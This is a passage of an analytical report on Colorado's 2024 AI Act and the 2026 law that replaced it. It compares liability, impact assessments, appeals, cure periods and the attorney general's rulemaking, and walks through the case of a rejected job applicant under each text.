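| Independence Institute coalition | August 2027 | Wanted targeted improvements |
| Polis, Weiser and four other officials | January 2027 | Wanted a new framework |
| TechNet | None known | To amend both Senate bills; praised House Bill 1008 |
| BSA | None known; welcomed June 2026 | Wanted simpler rules; opposed the Senate Bill 4 amendment |
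| ITI | None known | To amend Senate Bill 25-318; no known position on Senate Bill 4 |
| Labor and consumer groups | None | Wanted a stronger law; many supported Senate Bill 4 |

Simon, a lawyer, thought the industry had won very little, because it had spent heavily for a few extra months and every duty in the 2024 law remained. He took this as proof of the law's resilience. Titone and Oduro had expected the extra time to lead to repeal or a weaker law. Their prediction proved more accurate, as the legislature replaced the law in May 2026, seven weeks before it was due to take effect.

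## The disputed provisions and what replaced them in 2026

The law that Polis signed in May 2026 dropped the parts of the Colorado AI Act that companies had fought hardest, including the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments. It kept notices to consumers and human review of decisions, and it added rules on who is liable when software leads to unlawful discrimination.

### How the replacement came about

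After the special session of August 2025, Polis convened a working group to negotiate a new law before June 30, 2026. Its members included technology companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). The group's March 2026 draft became the basis for Senate Bill 26-189.

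In April, Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged the 2024 law in federal court on constitutional grounds, and the Justice Department intervened. On April 27 the court blocked enforcement. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, calls the order a temporary restraining order, while Arnold & Porter calls it a stay. According to the firm, the court did not rule on the merits and acted because the working group's bill was likely to supersede the law. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the 2024 law that summer.

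The case therefore left the constitutional question open. It came after the working group's draft, so it could not have influenced the draft's contents, though it may have made legislators more eager to pass a new law.

The Senate received the bill on May 1 and Polis signed it on May 14, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). CBS News reported "broad bipartisan support". The cosponsors included Senator Baisley and Representative Titone, who had disagreed over delay. The ACLU and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce both supported the bill.

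Rodriguez said money had doomed the 2024 law. Companies lobbied heavily, but Polis and Weiser also wanted changes, so money is probably only part of the explanation.

Critics also complained of a closed process. The dates give them some support, since the bill became law within two weeks of its introduction.

### The points of dispute

The table compares the three texts. It shows Senate Bill 25-318 as Rodriguez introduced it in April 2025, before he tried to turn it into a simple delay.

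| Issue | 2024 law | Senate Bill 25-318 | 2026 replacement law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care against unlawful treatment or impact | Any breach of existing discrimination law; no duty of care | No separate definition or duty; existing law applies |
| Developer and deployer | Both owe reasonable care; no rule for dividing damages | Mainly disclosure duties; exemptions for some developers | Each pays according to its fault |
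| Impact assessments and risk programs | Most deployers with 50 or more employees | Larger deployers whose systems decide without meaningful human involvement | None |
| Appeal | Adverse decisions generally, with human review if technically feasible | Only over wrong data or unlawful inferences, and not if the job is filled | Human review on request, if commercially reasonable |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None | None |
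| Right to cure | Defense for companies that find and fix their own violations | Same defense, but with a seven-day limit and only for minor violations | 60 days after a notice from the attorney general, until 2030 |

In their December 2024 draft, the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and Colorado Chamber of Commerce called the phrase "unlawful differential treatment or impact" potentially vague. They wanted algorithmic discrimination to mean a violation of existing state or federal law. Senate Bill 25-318 used nearly the same wording but added local law and named statutes such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) dropped the definition of algorithmic discrimination. It allows a developer or deployer to be held liable under the state's ordinary discrimination laws, and using automated technology is not a defense.

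The case for this approach is consistency, since a company would otherwise have to work out whether a result that was lawful under civil rights law might still breach the AI law. But existing law mostly applies after the harm, when somebody suspects discrimination and brings a case, whereas the duty of reasonable care applied earlier. Consumer groups lost that preventive duty, though not necessarily the protection against unintended discrimination, because the 2026 law leaves in place any existing prohibition of a practice based on its effect.

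Senate Bill 25-318 would have changed the split between developers and deployers mainly by narrowing who counted as a developer. It would have exempted companies that released their model weights (the numerical parameters that help determine a model's output) under an open license, companies that did not promote their systems for consequential decisions, and companies whose contracts ruled out such use. The maker of a general-purpose language model could probably have avoided a developer's duties by forbidding customers to use it for hiring.

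Under the 2026 law, courts instead divide fault between the developer and the deployer. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to. The August 2025 deal collapsed over joint and several liability, and the 2026 law creates none beyond what existing law permits.

Joint liability would have let applicants collect damages without first working out which company caused the bias. The new law gives vendors the divided liability they wanted, but it voids contract clauses that make one party pay for the other's discrimination. Otherwise, a large vendor could have used its bargaining power to pass its share back to its customers. As an exception, a vendor that has met its documentation duties can still have a customer cover claims from a use the vendor never intended. Holland & Knight (2026) thought the change called for an immediate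 review of AI vendor contracts.

Impact assessments were meant to catch bias before anyone lost a job or a loan because of it. Weiser had wanted to leave them to developers, but the 2026 law doesn't require developers or deployers to do them. Deployers only have to keep records of their compliance for three years.

This is more than industry had asked for in its own draft, which did not propose abolishing assessments. The three associations had proposed limiting assessments to one a year and creating a presumption of compliance for systems that followed a recognized risk framework.

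The outcome on appeals was better for consumers. Senate Bill 25-318 would have excluded from appeal "competitive decisions", in which a favorable decision for one person necessarily means an adverse one for another. The bill's example was a job with no remaining openings. This exclusion would have denied an appeal to most rejected job applicants, however badly the software had treated them. There is a practical case for it, because an employer can't give one job to two people.

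The 2026 law has no such exclusion. It also defines "meaningful human review", which the 2024 law did not. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. But companies owe this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". That probably gives them more room to refuse than the old test of technical feasibility, because reviewing thousands of applicants can be technically feasible but expensive.

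Both later texts dropped the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. Industry had wanted developers to keep documentation and hand it over only when he had reasonable cause to suspect a violation. The argument for reporting is that a regulator can't investigate a problem nobody has told him about. The argument against it is that a company that must report any bias it finds has a reason not to look hard.

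Senate Bill 25-318 was stricter than the 2024 law on curing violations. A company would have had seven days to fix a violation after discovering it, and would have had to show that the violation was inadvertent, involved no negligence and affected fewer than 1,000 consumers. Under the 2026 law, if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible, he must send the company a notice and give it 60 days to fix the violation before taking action. He can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations, so it is risky for a company to ignore the law until it receives a notice. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to Arnold & Porter.

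The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming the department would need 0.4 of a full-time position. With so little staff and no reports coming in, the department will probably depend on complaints.

### One rejected applicant under the three texts

Suppose the retailer with 400 employees uses a vendor's ranking software as the vendor intended, and rejects a 58-year-old applicant whom the software ranked low. It later turns out that the software disfavored older people.

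Under the 2024 law, the vendor had to give the retailer documentation, and the retailer had to give the applicant a notice, reasons and an appeal. The retailer also had to report the discrimination to the attorney general, who could take action against either company for failing to use reasonable care. The applicant could not sue under the AI law, but could still bring any claim they had under existing discrimination law.

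Senate Bill 25-318 would have given this applicant much less. It exempted hiring from outside the company. The exemption covered employers of any size until the end of March 2027, and those with fewer than 500 employees for two years after that. Until April 2029, therefore, the retailer would have owed the applicant no notice, reasons or appeal. The retailer would only have had to use the software as intended, meet a condition on the system's training data, and make available any suitable impact assessment the vendor had supplied.

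From April 2029, the retailer would have been too large for the exemption and would have had to give the applicant a notice and reasons. The applicant still could not have appealed if the job had been filled. The vendor would have had to give the retailer documentation from January 2027, though the bill excused small startups from part of this requirement.

Under the 2026 law, the vendor must tell the retailer what the software is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, what its known limits are, and how to monitor it and review its results. The retailer must notify applicants that it uses the software; a prominent link on the application page is enough. Within 30 days of the rejection, the retailer must describe the decision and the software's role in it in plain language, and explain the applicant's rights. The applicant can then ask for the software's name and developer, and for the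 kinds and sources of personal data it used. The applicant can also correct factual errors and request human review.

The retailer no longer has to give its principal reasons for rejecting an applicant, who may therefore learn that software played a part without learning why it ranked them low. The right to correct data doesn't cover scores or predictions, so the applicant can correct a wrong employment date but not the ranking.

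If the applicant wins a discrimination case, the new rules divide liability by fault. For example, if a court awards $100,000 and finds the vendor 70% at fault for how it trained the software and the retailer 30% at fault for ignoring the monitoring instructions, the vendor owes $70,000 and the retailer $30,000. If the vendor is bankrupt, the applicant may never collect the $70,000, unless existing law allows recovery from the retailer. Under the joint liability in Rodriguez's August 2025 bill, the retailer might have had to pay the full $100,000. If the vendor had sold the software only for scheduling shifts and the retailer had used it to rank applicants, the vendor would not be liable under the new rules.

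### The rules for the new law

By January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect, the attorney general must adopt rules on consumer rights and on notices after adverse decisions. He may also clarify when software "materially influences" a decision, which is the new test for whether the law applies.

This test is narrower than the old "substantial factor" test because the output must affect the outcome and be more than a minimal factor. But the law now covers a wider range of technology. It applies to any technology that uses personal data and computation to help make a decision about someone, even if it isn't AI, so a simple scoring formula could count.

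Weiser filed proposed rules on August 11, 2026, along with rules for a new chatbot law. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* promised a revised draft by September 23 for those who commented early. The interim draft is dated October 6, and the public hearing was on October 26.

Industry mainly wanted more time. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked that duties under the rules begin at least twelve months after the final version. Weiser's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objected that such a statement would not bind future enforcement or give companies anything concrete to plan around. He also wanted the office to publish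 an estimate of compliance costs and narrow a presumption about when software materially influences a decision. Technology and banking groups also sought changes, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

The complaint about timing is fair, since companies can't design their notices with much confidence before they know what the notices must contain. But legislators wrote the January date into the statute, and the attorney general probably can't move it by rule. Crenshaw anticipated this and asked him to state on the record if he lacked the power. The 60-day cure period already gives some protection to companies that make honest mistakes.

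By contrast, the privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay filed comments asking for stronger rules, and EPIC's Kara Williams testified at the hearing. It is unclear whether Weiser had issued final rules by early December. California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on January 1 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), so companies active in both states have to meet two sets of rules at once.

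In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement suggesting that this ban might preempt even the narrower Colorado law. The agency reasons that the liability provisions pressure developers to alter their models' outputs, and that altering them could itself be unlawful. A proposed statement does not overturn a state law, so companies still have to prepare for January.

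### The outcome and ITI's published principles

The 2026 law fits ITI's view that legislators should start from existing law and fill the gaps. It leaves discrimination to civil rights law and adds notices and human review, which help people find out that software affected a decision about them and challenge the result. It is still risk-based because it covers only decisions about important matters such as jobs, credit and housing.

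The Colorado law only partly matches ITI's framework on responsibility. It has no separate category for the framework's "integrators", but it excludes a company that has no actual knowledge that its component ended up in a decision-making system. A language model's maker would have no duties under the law if a payroll company built the model into a hiring tool without the maker's knowledge. If the maker had marketed the model for that purpose, it would count as a developer.

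The new law is further from ITI's principles on technical standards than the old one was. It doesn't mention the federal risk framework that the 2024 law recognized, and it drops the risk assessments that ITI's idea of "auditability" depends on. It is also still a state law, whereas ITI wanted federal law to override such laws.

Even the close matches are not evidence that ITI influenced the text. When he signed the original bill, Polis asked for a law closer to existing discrimination rules, and three other associations proposed specific wording for such a law in December 2024. ITI did not testify on the 2026 bill and is not known to have commented on the rules.
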